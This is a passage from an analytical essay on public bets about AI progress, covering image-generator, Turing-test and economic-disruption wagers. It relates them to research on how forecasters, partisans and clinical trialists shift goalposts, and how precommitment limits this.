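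They might not learn much about his opinion of AI even from a formal loss. He had doubted that AI would be as important as its promoters said, and readers of his announcement immediately pointed out that exams have little to do with most jobs. Another reader attacked the argument from base rates, arguing that someone who always predicts that new technologies will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every important one until everybody else has noticed it.

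Caplan has since made a bet closer to his original doubt. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agreed to pay Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if the world economy in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Fourfold growth in 20 years would take about 7.2% a year, while 3% a year would make the economy only 1.8 times as large.

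Caplan is risking $5,000 to win $1,000, so he needs to be at least 83% sure that neither will happen. He can believe this and still expect AI to get top marks in economics without contradiction. So the exam bet may have changed his view of AI's abilities but not of its effect on the economy.

### Vitor's five pictures

Vitor and the blogger Scott Alexander bet on whether AI could draw what people asked for. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could produce attractive pictures, but it mixed up which details belonged to which subject. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

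Alexander expected such problems to disappear within a few months. Vitor thought the problems showed that the systems had no internal model of the world, and that a proper fix might be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. He reminded Alexander of an earlier forecast, which he considered equally naive, that models hundreds of times larger than GPT-3 would exist by about then.

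They staked $100 each. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts and have it make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer gwern would judge any disagreement.

This was a low bar. A generator with a 6.7% chance of getting each picture right, if its attempts were independent, would have a 50% chance of at least one success in ten, and so a 50% chance of passing at least three prompts. Vitor was betting that three years later, the best system in the world would still get fewer than about one picture in fifteen right.

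#### A victory claimed too soon

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won "the three-year bet in three months". He thought three of the results from Google's Imagen were right. Some models at the time refused to draw people, so he had allowed robots instead.

Many of Alexander's readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff assess the pictures, and they accepted only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the robot with the basketball wasn't recognizably a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

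The table shows how later systems did. Chen's team judged the pictures from September 2022 and January 2024. Alexander judged the rest, and gwern agreed that he had won in June 2025.

| Picture | Imagen, Sept. 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key | No | No | No | Yes |
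| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child in a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut holding a fox in lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Even people with good reason to be careful disagreed about individual pictures. Before the January 2024 test, prediction market users had put the chance that Chen would declare Alexander the winner at 62%, and some were furious when he found only two successes. In December 2024 a LessWrong reader gave Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, one more than Alexander later gave what seem to be the same pictures. The basketball's color remained hard to judge. In 2022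 Chen's team had thought it more orange than red. Gwern was willing to call the final one red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

None of this affected the result. On 8 July 2025, Alexander (2025) reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT had got all five right at the first attempt. A generator that was right only 6.7% of the time would have had less than a 1 in 700,000 chance of doing that. Without the basketball, he would still have had four successes, one more than he needed.

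But Alexander's original forecast was wrong by the strict standard of Chen's team, which he later thought justified. He had expected the problem to go away in months, and after a year and a half the team still counted only two successes out of five. He won anyway because the bet gave him until 2025. Progress was slower than he had predicted but faster than Vitor had, so the result alone could mislead readers about how well he had judged its speed.

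#### What Vitor conceded

Vitor conceded within days of the announcement but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim, apologized for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander acknowledged the complaint in *Open Thread 390*, agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized.

The change of terms was presumably the one about robots. Alexander writes in his account of the bet that "we agreed" to it, which is hard to reconcile with the later apology. The change didn't affect the outcome, because by 2025 the models could draw people. But it shows that an enthusiast can also adjust the terms in his own favor, probably without noticing.

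Vitor doesn't seem to have said whether losing changed his wider view. He could honestly conclude either that image generators now have something like an internal model of the world or that drawing a fox in lipstick never required one. The second conclusion would look like goalpost shifting, since he had called this weakness "the very heart of the issue", but it might be true. The bet's terms provided no way to determine which conclusion was right.

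*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* includes some evidence for the skeptics' side. ChatGPT still made mistakes when Alexander asked for an image of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. A skeptic would say that someone who really understood the instruction could work through it piece by piece, however long it was. Alexander's explanation is plausible, but he admitted he couldn't prove it.

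Gary Marcus, who wasn't a party to the bet, called Alexander's post a "straw man" and suggested that the prompts might have got into the model's training data. That worry was reasonable, since the prompts had been public for three years. Alexander replied that the model did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty, which is the right way to check. The "straw man" charge is harder to dismiss, because Vitor could concede only for himself, and other skeptics had never agreed that these five pictures would settle anything. Alexander ended his post by inviting anyone who still disagreed to bet with him, and the writer Freddie deBoer later offered him a wager on the economy.

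### Why skeptics' losses arrive first

Bets like Barnett's give a misleading picture of skeptics' accuracy, because skeptics can lose before the deadline but can't win until it passes. For example, a skeptic who bets that AI won't do something by 2030 loses in 2025 if AI does it then, but has to wait until 2030 to win.

Suppose 100 skeptics each make a ten-year bet of this kind. Each event has the same chance of happening every year, about 6.7%, so each skeptic has exactly a 50% chance of winning. On average the bets would turn out like this:

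| Years since the bets began | Skeptics who have lost | Skeptics who have won | Bets still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 87 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| 6 | 34 | 0 | 66 |
| 8 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

After four years, skeptics would have lost all 24 of the bets settled by then, even though they were as likely to be right as their opponents. Daniel Litt's bet on AI's ability to write a first-rate mathematics paper also settled early, when he conceded in August 2026.

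A bet that economists and AI researchers made in August 2026 has the same structure. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side expecting explosive growth wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any point before the end of 2033. The skeptics can't win until 2033 is over. A list of settled bets compiled in 2030 could therefore include this one only as a loss for the skeptics.

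Early concessions can make the bias worse. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded the 2030 bet about six years before its deadline. Their opponents could also have conceded early if progress had stalled, but they would have had less reason to, since a breakthrough in 2029 might still have won them the bet. Brooks grades some of his "no earlier than" dates early, which has the opposite effect because it lets a skeptic record a success before the deadline.

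Alexander and Vitor avoided most of this by setting a single test date, 1 June 2025, before which neither could formally win. Alexander still claimed victory in 2022. If Chen's team had been more lenient, the bet would have ended almost three years early. Vitor had no similar chance to win early, because an AI's failure to draw a picture that September couldn't have settled the bet.

A fairer count would start with every bet made in a given year and wait until all their deadlines had passed. Until then, it should list the open bets next to the settled ones. Marcus's bet with Brundage is still open. Forecasters have favored Marcus from the start, but he can't win before 2028.

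## Open bets on the Turing test, the economy and the AI market

Marcus's bet with Brundage and Alexander's bet on image generators both measure AI by the tasks it can do. Other skeptics have chosen different measures. In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In February 2026 Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy would stay roughly normal for three years. AI could easily pass the Turing test while having almost no effect on the economy, and deBoer could lose because of a severe slump unrelated to AI.

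### Kapor against Kurzweil

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made the first bet on the Long Bets site against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting human-level AI by 2029. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The rules are much stricter than most people's idea of a Turing test. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, describes a trial with three judges, three human volunteers and one computer:

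1. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
2. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

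The computer must pass both parts. The ranking prevents it from winning just because the judges call everyone human. All the candidates can invent life stories, so a judge can't catch the computer just by asking where it went to school.

A committee of three picks the judges. Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member. The Marcus–Brundage bet has no such fallback.

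The rules still leave some gaps. A session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil doesn't say whether the computer has to pass one, most or all of them. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even from outside the body. That presumably stops judges from using AI detectors, but by 2029 it may be hard to find a judge who never thinks with the help of a chatbot.

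### Why five-minute conversations don't settle the bet

Language models have already passed shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then pick the human. They told two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, to adopt a humanlike persona. Participants picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the humans it was up against. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time.

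The researchers preregistered the experiment, randomized the conversations and ran the test on two separate groups of people. Having judges pick between two candidates also makes the test harder to game than having them judge one at a time, because they can compare the machine with a human.

A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) had used "pass" in a weaker sense. Each participant talked to only one partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. Under Kapor's rules, a similar gap could make the computer fail the ranking test.

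The biggest difference is the length of the interviews. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge has an independent 10% chance of catching the machine in each five-minute period. The machine goes undetected in 90% of five-minute chats but only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of two-hour interviews, and it has about a 2% chance of fooling at least two judges out of three. A second machine with a 2% chance of being caught in each period goes undetected in 62% of two-hour interviews and fools at least two judges 67% of the time. The two machines would be hard to tell apart in a five-minute test, where the first goes undetected 90% of the time and the second 98%.

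Kapor's committee can also choose much tougher judges than ordinary participants. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier online experiment in which people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were better at spotting the AI. Participants relied mostly on linguistic style and on social and emotional cues. An expert with two hours could do much more, such as teach each candidate an invented card game and ask about its rules an hour later.

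Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, but greater ability doesn't necessarily help them pass the test. A machine that can prove theorems has to hide that ability, make plausible mistakes and avoid sounding like an assistant for two hours. The bet therefore measures imitation, an unusual skill for an AI company to work on.

Nobody seems to have held a session under these rules yet. Anyone who wants one before the final session in 2029 has to pay for it, unless the Long Now Foundation calls for it. Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. In 2025, forecasters on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question with 525 forecasters, gave an AI an 85% chance of passing before 2030.

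Kurzweil hasn't tried to win his bet with an easier test. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor it was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

### DeBoer's 17 conditions

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, Freddie deBoer offered to bet $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy by 14 February 2029. He thinks arguments about what AI can do are mostly a waste of time, and says he will take extreme claims seriously when someone can show him the effects now.

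DeBoer chose economic statistics because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", as he puts it in a passage that economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. He argues that terms like AGI have no scientific definition and let people endlessly change the criteria. If AI is about to revolutionize everything, he expects the effects to show up as lost jobs, soaring productivity, collapsing wages or extreme concentrations of wealth.

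The Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces all 17 conditions. DeBoer loses if any condition is false on the final day. Changes are measured from February 2026 unless the table gives another period.

| Indicator | What deBoer needs |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | At most 18% |
| Labor force participation, ages 25–54 | At least 68% |
| Jobs in any single occupational category | No fall of 50% or more |
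| GDP, after inflation | Between −30% and +35% |
| Nonfarm labor productivity | Growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 stock index | Between −60% and +225% |
| Consumer price inflation, three-year average | Between −2% and +18% a year |
| Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 | Between 2% and 35% |
| Share of the S&P 500's value in its five largest companies | At most 65% |
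| Jobs in professional and business services | Fall of at most 35% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | Fall of at most 45% |
| Median wage in computer and mathematical occupations, after inflation | Fall of at most 60% |
| College wage premium (how much more graduates earn than people who finished only high school) | At least 30% |
| Gini coefficient (inequality, from 0 to 1) | Below 0.60 |
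| Top 1%'s share of income | Below 35% |
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | Below 30% |
| Median household income, relative to the mean | Fall of at most 40% |

Most of these limits are very wide. When deBoer made the offer, US unemployment was a little over 4%, so AI could put more than 20 million people out of work without breaking the first condition. GDP could grow by 10.5% a year for three years, and the stock market by 48% a year. One Manifold user complained that growth just short of the limit would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, but deBoer would still win the bet.

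The limit on productivity (output per hour of work) is tighter. A 20% rise over three years requires growth of about 6.3% a year. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) gives growth in 2025 as 2.7%, which is less than half that rate but nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade.

The productivity limit makes the upper limit on GDP almost redundant. If GDP grew by 35% while productivity grew by only 20%, Americans would have to work roughly 12.5% more hours. An AI boom that replaced workers would reduce hours worked, so deBoer would almost certainly lose on productivity first.

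DeBoer argues that the internet and the smartphone changed culture profoundly but left productivity growth about where it was in the mid-1990s. He omits the decade or so after 1995, when productivity grew unusually fast and many economists gave computers much of the credit. That boom weakens his argument, but it supports his bet because it was far too small to breach the limits he set.

#### The condition that could sink him

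DeBoer is most likely to lose on the condition about occupational categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 22 major civilian groups, such as healthcare support, and roughly 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. A 50% fall within three years would be astonishing if "category" means a major group, but could quite easily happen somewhere if it means a detailed occupation.

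Suppose each category has a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 22 does is about 2%, and the chance that at least one of 800 does is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. DeBoer could lose the bet because one small occupation shrank by half, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include this condition. The LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

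Traders on Manifold gave the condition about job categories a 71% chance of holding and the one about productivity a 78% chance. Traders in a separate market gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions. If the conditions were independent, the chance that the job and productivity conditions and the next three on the list all held would be only 34%. Traders evidently expected the conditions to fail together or not at all, as would happen if AI transformed the whole economy at once.

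Several of the statistics also come out after a delay. The Census Bureau, for example, publishes its main inequality figures each September for the previous year. On 14 February 2029 the latest figures would cover 2027, so they would not show a sudden change in 2028.

### Alexander's ten years

According to TBPN Digest, Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten instead. DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, the trick of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bet was still unsettled on 18 February 2026, and the two don't seem to have agreed on terms since. This account comes from a summary of an interview with deBoer, so Alexander might describe the exchange differently.

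Ten years fits Alexander's stated beliefs. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

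Interpolating between his dates gives about a 29% chance that AGI arrives by early 2029. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by deBoer's deadline is at most 0.29 × 0.25, or about 7%. The actual chance is lower, because AGI that arrived in 2028 would have only about a year to spread. A smaller disruption could still breach one of the 17 conditions, but Alexander had good reason to reject a three-year term.

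He set out these numbers in June, four months after deBoer's offer, so the argument could have influenced them. DeBoer also has some grounds for his complaint, because Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and now says he mostly defers to longer timelines.

DeBoer's terms would be a better test of the people who predict mass unemployment soon. TBPN Digest presents him as responding to a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that half of all jobs will disappear within a couple of years. Amodei's widely reported warning in 2025 was narrower, covering half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Someone who really expected half of all jobs to disappear within a couple of years should be eager to bet that unemployment will pass 18%.

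### Wrong about ability, right about the economy

Kapor and deBoer are both skeptics, but they could easily get opposite results. The table shows the four possible combinations if Alexander had accepted deBoer's terms. The percentages combine the forecasters' 85% for a computer passing the Turing test with the traders' 61% for a deBoer win. They are only a rough guide because they assume the two outcomes are independent, which is probably not quite true.

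| | Economy stays within deBoer's limits | Economy breaches a limit |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes Kapor's test | Kapor loses, deBoer wins (52%) | Both lose (33%) |
| No computer passes | Both win (9%) | Kapor wins, deBoer loses (6%) |

The most likely combination is that the skeptic about AI's ability loses and the skeptic about its economic effects wins. The user zeshen expects something similar and thinks models will beat benchmarks faster than even the most optimistic people expect, but that the benchmarks will be increasingly disconnected from reality.

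Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but he isn't persuaded by deBoer's skepticism at all. He thinks many or all of the limits will be broken within six or eight years. If deBoer won in 2029, Kling would have no reason to change his mind, because he had expected that result. It would count only against people who had predicted upheaval by then.

Conversely, AI could do the work of millions of programmers and call-center staff even if an expert could still tell within two hours that it wasn't human. Companies mainly need software to do a job cheaply and rarely need it to pass for a person. Most customers would not object to using an obviously artificial accountant if it got their taxes right.

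### Recessions and other outside causes

Economic bets have a weakness that Kapor's lacks, because things other than AI also move the economy. DeBoer seems to have worried about this. A commenter under Kling's post, evidently deBoer, replied to people who thought 18% unemployment was too high to be a real test. He noted that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and said it was hard to find limits that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't breach.

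The pandemic pushed unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020, but it had fallen below 7% by the end of that year. Since deBoer's condition applies only on the final day, a similar shock in 2027 probably wouldn't make him lose the bet, but one in January 2029 might.

A bet with a lower limit has the opposite problem. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) agreed to donate $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000. Grilo therefore needs to be at least 67% sure that unemployment won't average more than 8%. The condition doesn't mention AI, and annual unemployment was above 8% from 2009 to 2012 and again in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI.

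Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of pushing unemployment above 8% in 2027 and an ordinary recession has an independent 10% chance of doing the same. The chance that at least one does so is 19%. If Manheim won, the chance that AI alone would have been enough is only 10/19, or about 53%, so his win would be weak evidence about AI.

A higher limit makes a breach more informative, but smaller effects no longer change the bet's outcome. If AI raised unemployment to 12%, it would be one of the biggest economic events in decades, yet deBoer's unemployment condition would still hold. Bettors could instead compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, since a recession usually hurts both. But someone would have to decide which jobs belong in which group, and deBoer chose economic statistics to avoid that kind of argument.

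In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on growth of at least 15% within a year, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

The bet's terms measure growth from the previous peak, which rules out most rebounds. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then recovered to 95, it would have grown by almost 19%, but this wouldn't count because it would still be below its old peak. The US economy last grew by more than 15% in a year during the Second World War, so a cause other than AI could still decide the bet, but it would have to be extraordinary.

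### What a market crash would show

Two of deBoer's conditions concern the stock market, and they fit awkwardly with his skepticism. If investors decided that AI had been a bubble, share prices would fall, which is roughly what a skeptic would expect. DeBoer loses if the S&P 500 is down by more than 60%, so a severe enough crash of this kind would lose him the bet even though it supported his view.

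The limit is so wide that a crash is unlikely to breach it. The index fell by about 57% between its 2007 peak and its 2009 low, and deBoer would still meet this condition after another fall of that size. He would also meet it after an ordinary AI crash, but he would get no credit for having expected one.

A narrower bet on the shares or revenues of AI companies would catch such a crash, but it would test something different again. Share prices depend on what investors already expect. If they expect AI companies' profits to grow tenfold and the profits grow only fivefold, the shares may collapse even though AI is spreading quickly. Technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing. Revenue is closer to actual use, but it can fall when competition lowers prices. If AI companies sold twice as much computing at a third of the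 price, their revenue would fall by a third, and a skeptic could win a bet on falling revenue even though use had doubled.

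## Whether precommitment prevents goalpost shifting

Precommitment makes goalpost shifting easier to spot and sometimes more embarrassing, but it rarely makes it impossible. An outside judge can stop a skeptic from denying that a prediction failed or reinterpreting its wording, but he can still lose an ordinary bet, pay up, and say that the result proves little. A bet also doesn't help much if he chose a prediction that was never likely to fail.

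### Five ways to escape a failing prediction

A skeptic who predicts that AI won't do something can protect his view in five ways, four of them when AI seems to have done it and the fifth when he writes the prediction. The table shows how well three common safeguards work against each.

| Move | What the skeptic might say | Outside judge | Fixed text | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "The AI didn't do it" | Blocks it | Helps a little | Can make it worse |
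| Reinterpretation | "That isn't what I meant by 'driverless'" | Blocks it | Helps if precise | Can make it worse |
| Dismissal | "The AI did it, but that doesn't matter" | No effect | Helps only if it says what success would show | No effect |
| Replacement | "The real test is something else" | Blocks it for the original bet | Exposes it | The original debt remains |
| Safe terms | "Hallucinations will continue" | No effect | No effect | Helps if an opponent can refuse |

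Denial is a dispute about facts. In the bet on image generators, a bettor unwilling to concede could have insisted that the lipstick was on the astronaut, not the fox, but gwern was there to overrule him. A stake doesn't prevent denial, because someone who will lose $1,000 if the lipstick is on the fox has another reason to see it on the astronaut.

Precise wording leaves less room to dispute what a prediction means, but no wording anticipates every case, so a judge is still useful. For example, nobody had the authority to overrule Brooks when he put Waymo's taxis under "hemming and hawing".

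It is harder to stop a skeptic from dismissing a success as unimportant. A judge can rule that AI wrote a prize-worthy novel but can't make the skeptic care. The terms of a bet can at least record in advance how much a success would prove, although nobody can force the skeptic to keep that view afterward.

Fixing a prediction's wording doesn't stop a skeptic from replacing the test later, but it lets readers compare the new test with the old one. The shorter tables that Brooks adopted in July 2026 make this comparison harder because they don't keep the old wording and its explanation together.

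A skeptic who sets safe terms has no need to shift the goalposts later. For example, any judge would have to rule that copyright lawsuits continued in 2025. The best protection is an opponent who can turn the bet down, since nobody sensible would have bet at even odds that the lawsuits would stop. But opponents can make mistakes, as Scott Alexander thought Brundage did.

Some of these moves can also be honest. Barnett decided the MATH test was easier than he had thought, but he said so openly and still paid.

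### How experts explain failed forecasts

Philip Tetlock has studied what experts do when their forecasts fail. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts put probabilities on defined outcomes, so they couldn't hedge with words like "might". Tetlock went back to the experts about some of the forecasts once the outcomes were known.

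Experts who had been wrong were more likely than those who had been right to accept excuses for a failed forecast. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and his colleagues describe two classic excuses: that the predicted event almost happened, and that it will happen eventually. An expert who had predicted the breakup of Canada, for example, could point out that 49.4% of voters in Quebec chose sovereignty in the 1995 referendum. This excuse is reasonable, because a vote that close does suggest that the expert understood something. But experts who get a forecast right rarely volunteer that they almost got it wrong.

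In terms of the five moves, "it almost happened" is a form of dismissal, and "it will happen eventually" replaces the original date with a later one. An enthusiast who misses a deadline can use the second excuse, but a skeptic whose "no earlier than" date has failed can't, because the event has already happened. He has to argue that it didn't *really* happen or that it doesn't matter. This may be why disputes with AI skeptics are so often about what words like "driverless" and "understand" mean.

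#### Experts who precommitted

Part of Tetlock's study tested something very close to precommitment. He asked experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival view was correct. These answers, together with the experts' initial confidence, determine how much the outcome should change their minds.

Consider an expert who is 80% confident in her own view. She says that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening if she is right and a 70% chance if her rival is right. If it happens, her confidence should become

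(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 53%.

She can keep her view, but should now be barely more confident in it than in her rival's. Tetlock found that experts who lost these "reputational bets" usually changed their minds by much less than their own probability estimates implied they should. Experts who interpreted the world through one big idea were the most stubborn.

So writing down in advance what should change one's mind is not enough to make it change. But Tetlock's experts had made no public promises, and he kept their names confidential, so they lost no reputation by ignoring their earlier answers. Brooks and Marcus have more to lose because their readers can quote them.

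People can also feel vindicated by something they didn't predict. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls what American experts expected of the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals worried that President Reagan was pushing it back toward Stalinism, and conservatives thought it could be contained but would never change. Neither side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet almost everyone felt afterwards that they had been more or less right. Conservatives, for instance, decided that American pressure had forced the Soviets to transform. A dated prediction lets other people compare such explanations with the original forecast, though it doesn't stop anyone from offering them.

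### Keeping score and paying for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments put more pressure on people than Tetlock's original study did. Participants give probabilities for many events, update them as news arrives and receive a score. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
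|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

In a forecasting tournament, a skeptic who gives an event a 5% chance scores slightly better than one who gives it 40% if the event doesn't happen, and much worse if it does. Neither can improve a bad score by explaining that the event nearly didn't happen. Safe predictions don't help much, because everyone else can make them too.

Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied whether taking part in a forecasting tournament also changes people's attitudes. They thought people might become more flexible if they had to state their beliefs as probabilities and then see how accurate those were. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they hoped to bring together political factions that normally talk in stark alternatives, such as whether Donald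 Trump would start a ruinous trade war or save factory workers.

The two-year tournament covered events in US domestic politics. Active participants reported more moderate political attitudes than people who didn't forecast, according to a summary by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's research. They also thought the other side's attitudes were more moderate.

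This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about goalpost shifting. The researchers measured political attitudes, not whether people admitted that a particular forecast had failed. Moderate people may also be more willing to keep forecasting for two years, in which case some of the difference existed before the tournament began. And a tournament provides a lot of feedback, so its participants get much more practice at being wrong than someone who makes one bet and waits three years for the result.

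#### Small payments for correct answers

Payments for correct answers have a clearer effect. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether Democrats and Republicans believe different facts or just give answers that flatter their own party. In two experiments, they asked factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. They offered some randomly chosen participants a small reward for each correct answer.

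In the first experiment, the reward reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. In the second, the researchers also paid some participants a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap fell by about 80%. Apparently, many people had been guessing or giving answers that favored their party, and they stopped when it cost them money.

A skeptic who says in public that AI understands nothing may also be showing support for his side. If so, even a small bet could make him say what he actually expects. This may be the best argument for stakes like the $100 that Alexander and Vitor each risked.

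The result doesn't show that a stake prevents someone from reinterpreting a bet, though, because Bullock and colleagues had an answer key that participants couldn't argue with. To get the reward, participants had to give the answer they thought was correct. When the criteria are vague, money may encourage clever arguments instead of honesty. Someone who has bet on whether AI can "reliably" answer questions about novels, for example, can also try to win by persuading people that "reliably" means 99.9%.

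It is also unclear how much partisan disagreement is insincere. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* lists three possibilities: people believe the answers they give, make them up on the spot, or knowingly give answers they don't believe. It concludes that much more work is needed to tell these apart. A stake should have the least effect on a skeptic who sincerely believes what he says, because he expects to win.

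### What happens to registered outcomes in clinical trials

Medicine has tried precommitment on a much larger scale than AI commentary. A clinical trial might measure dozens of things, such as deaths, pain and time in hospital, and a few may show a benefit by chance. Before the trial starts, researchers are therefore supposed to register its planned outcomes in a public database that records the date. They name one or more primary outcomes, which matter most in deciding whether the treatment worked.

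Many medical researchers report something other than what they planned. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period in 2015. They compared each article with the trial's original plan and gave researchers credit for any change the article declared.

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported only 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that prohibit this.

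Audits that look only at primary outcomes usually find lower but substantial rates of discrepancies. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2009 study found discrepancies in 31% of 147 trials, and a 2017 study found them in 18% of 216 cancer trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports major discrepancies in 76 (27%) of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials. The most common, in 32 trials, was measuring the outcome at a different time than the researchers had registered.

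Registering a plan also does less to prevent goalpost shifting if researchers do it after the study starts. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 49 of 101 trials were registered only after they began. The primary outcome had changed in 23 trials, and none of the 23 articles mentioned the change.

The researchers weren't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. In the colorectal trials, the auditors could work out the effect of 16 of the changes, and only six made the results look more statistically significant. Some of the others may have been careless mistakes or sensible responses to practical problems. But readers can't judge the reason for a change if the article doesn't mention it.

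#### How the researchers replied

Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed the replies from 20 of the research teams.

Several of the replies resemble defenses a forecaster could give for a failed prediction. Some teams denied misreporting outcomes that they had misreported. Others argued that they didn't have to register an outcome because another one "necessarily implied" it, or that the outcome belonged to a special category with looser rules. Some said that switching doesn't matter if the main results are unlikely to change. A few complained that trials are very hard work.

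One of the stronger replies came from a team testing blood pressure drugs, which said it had published its plan before anyone could see which patients had received which drug. If so, the researchers couldn't have picked outcomes because they looked good. Goldacre's team answered that the guidelines require researchers to declare any change made after a trial starts, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes on record. The rule seems right, since readers shouldn't have to take the researchers' word for when they saw the data.

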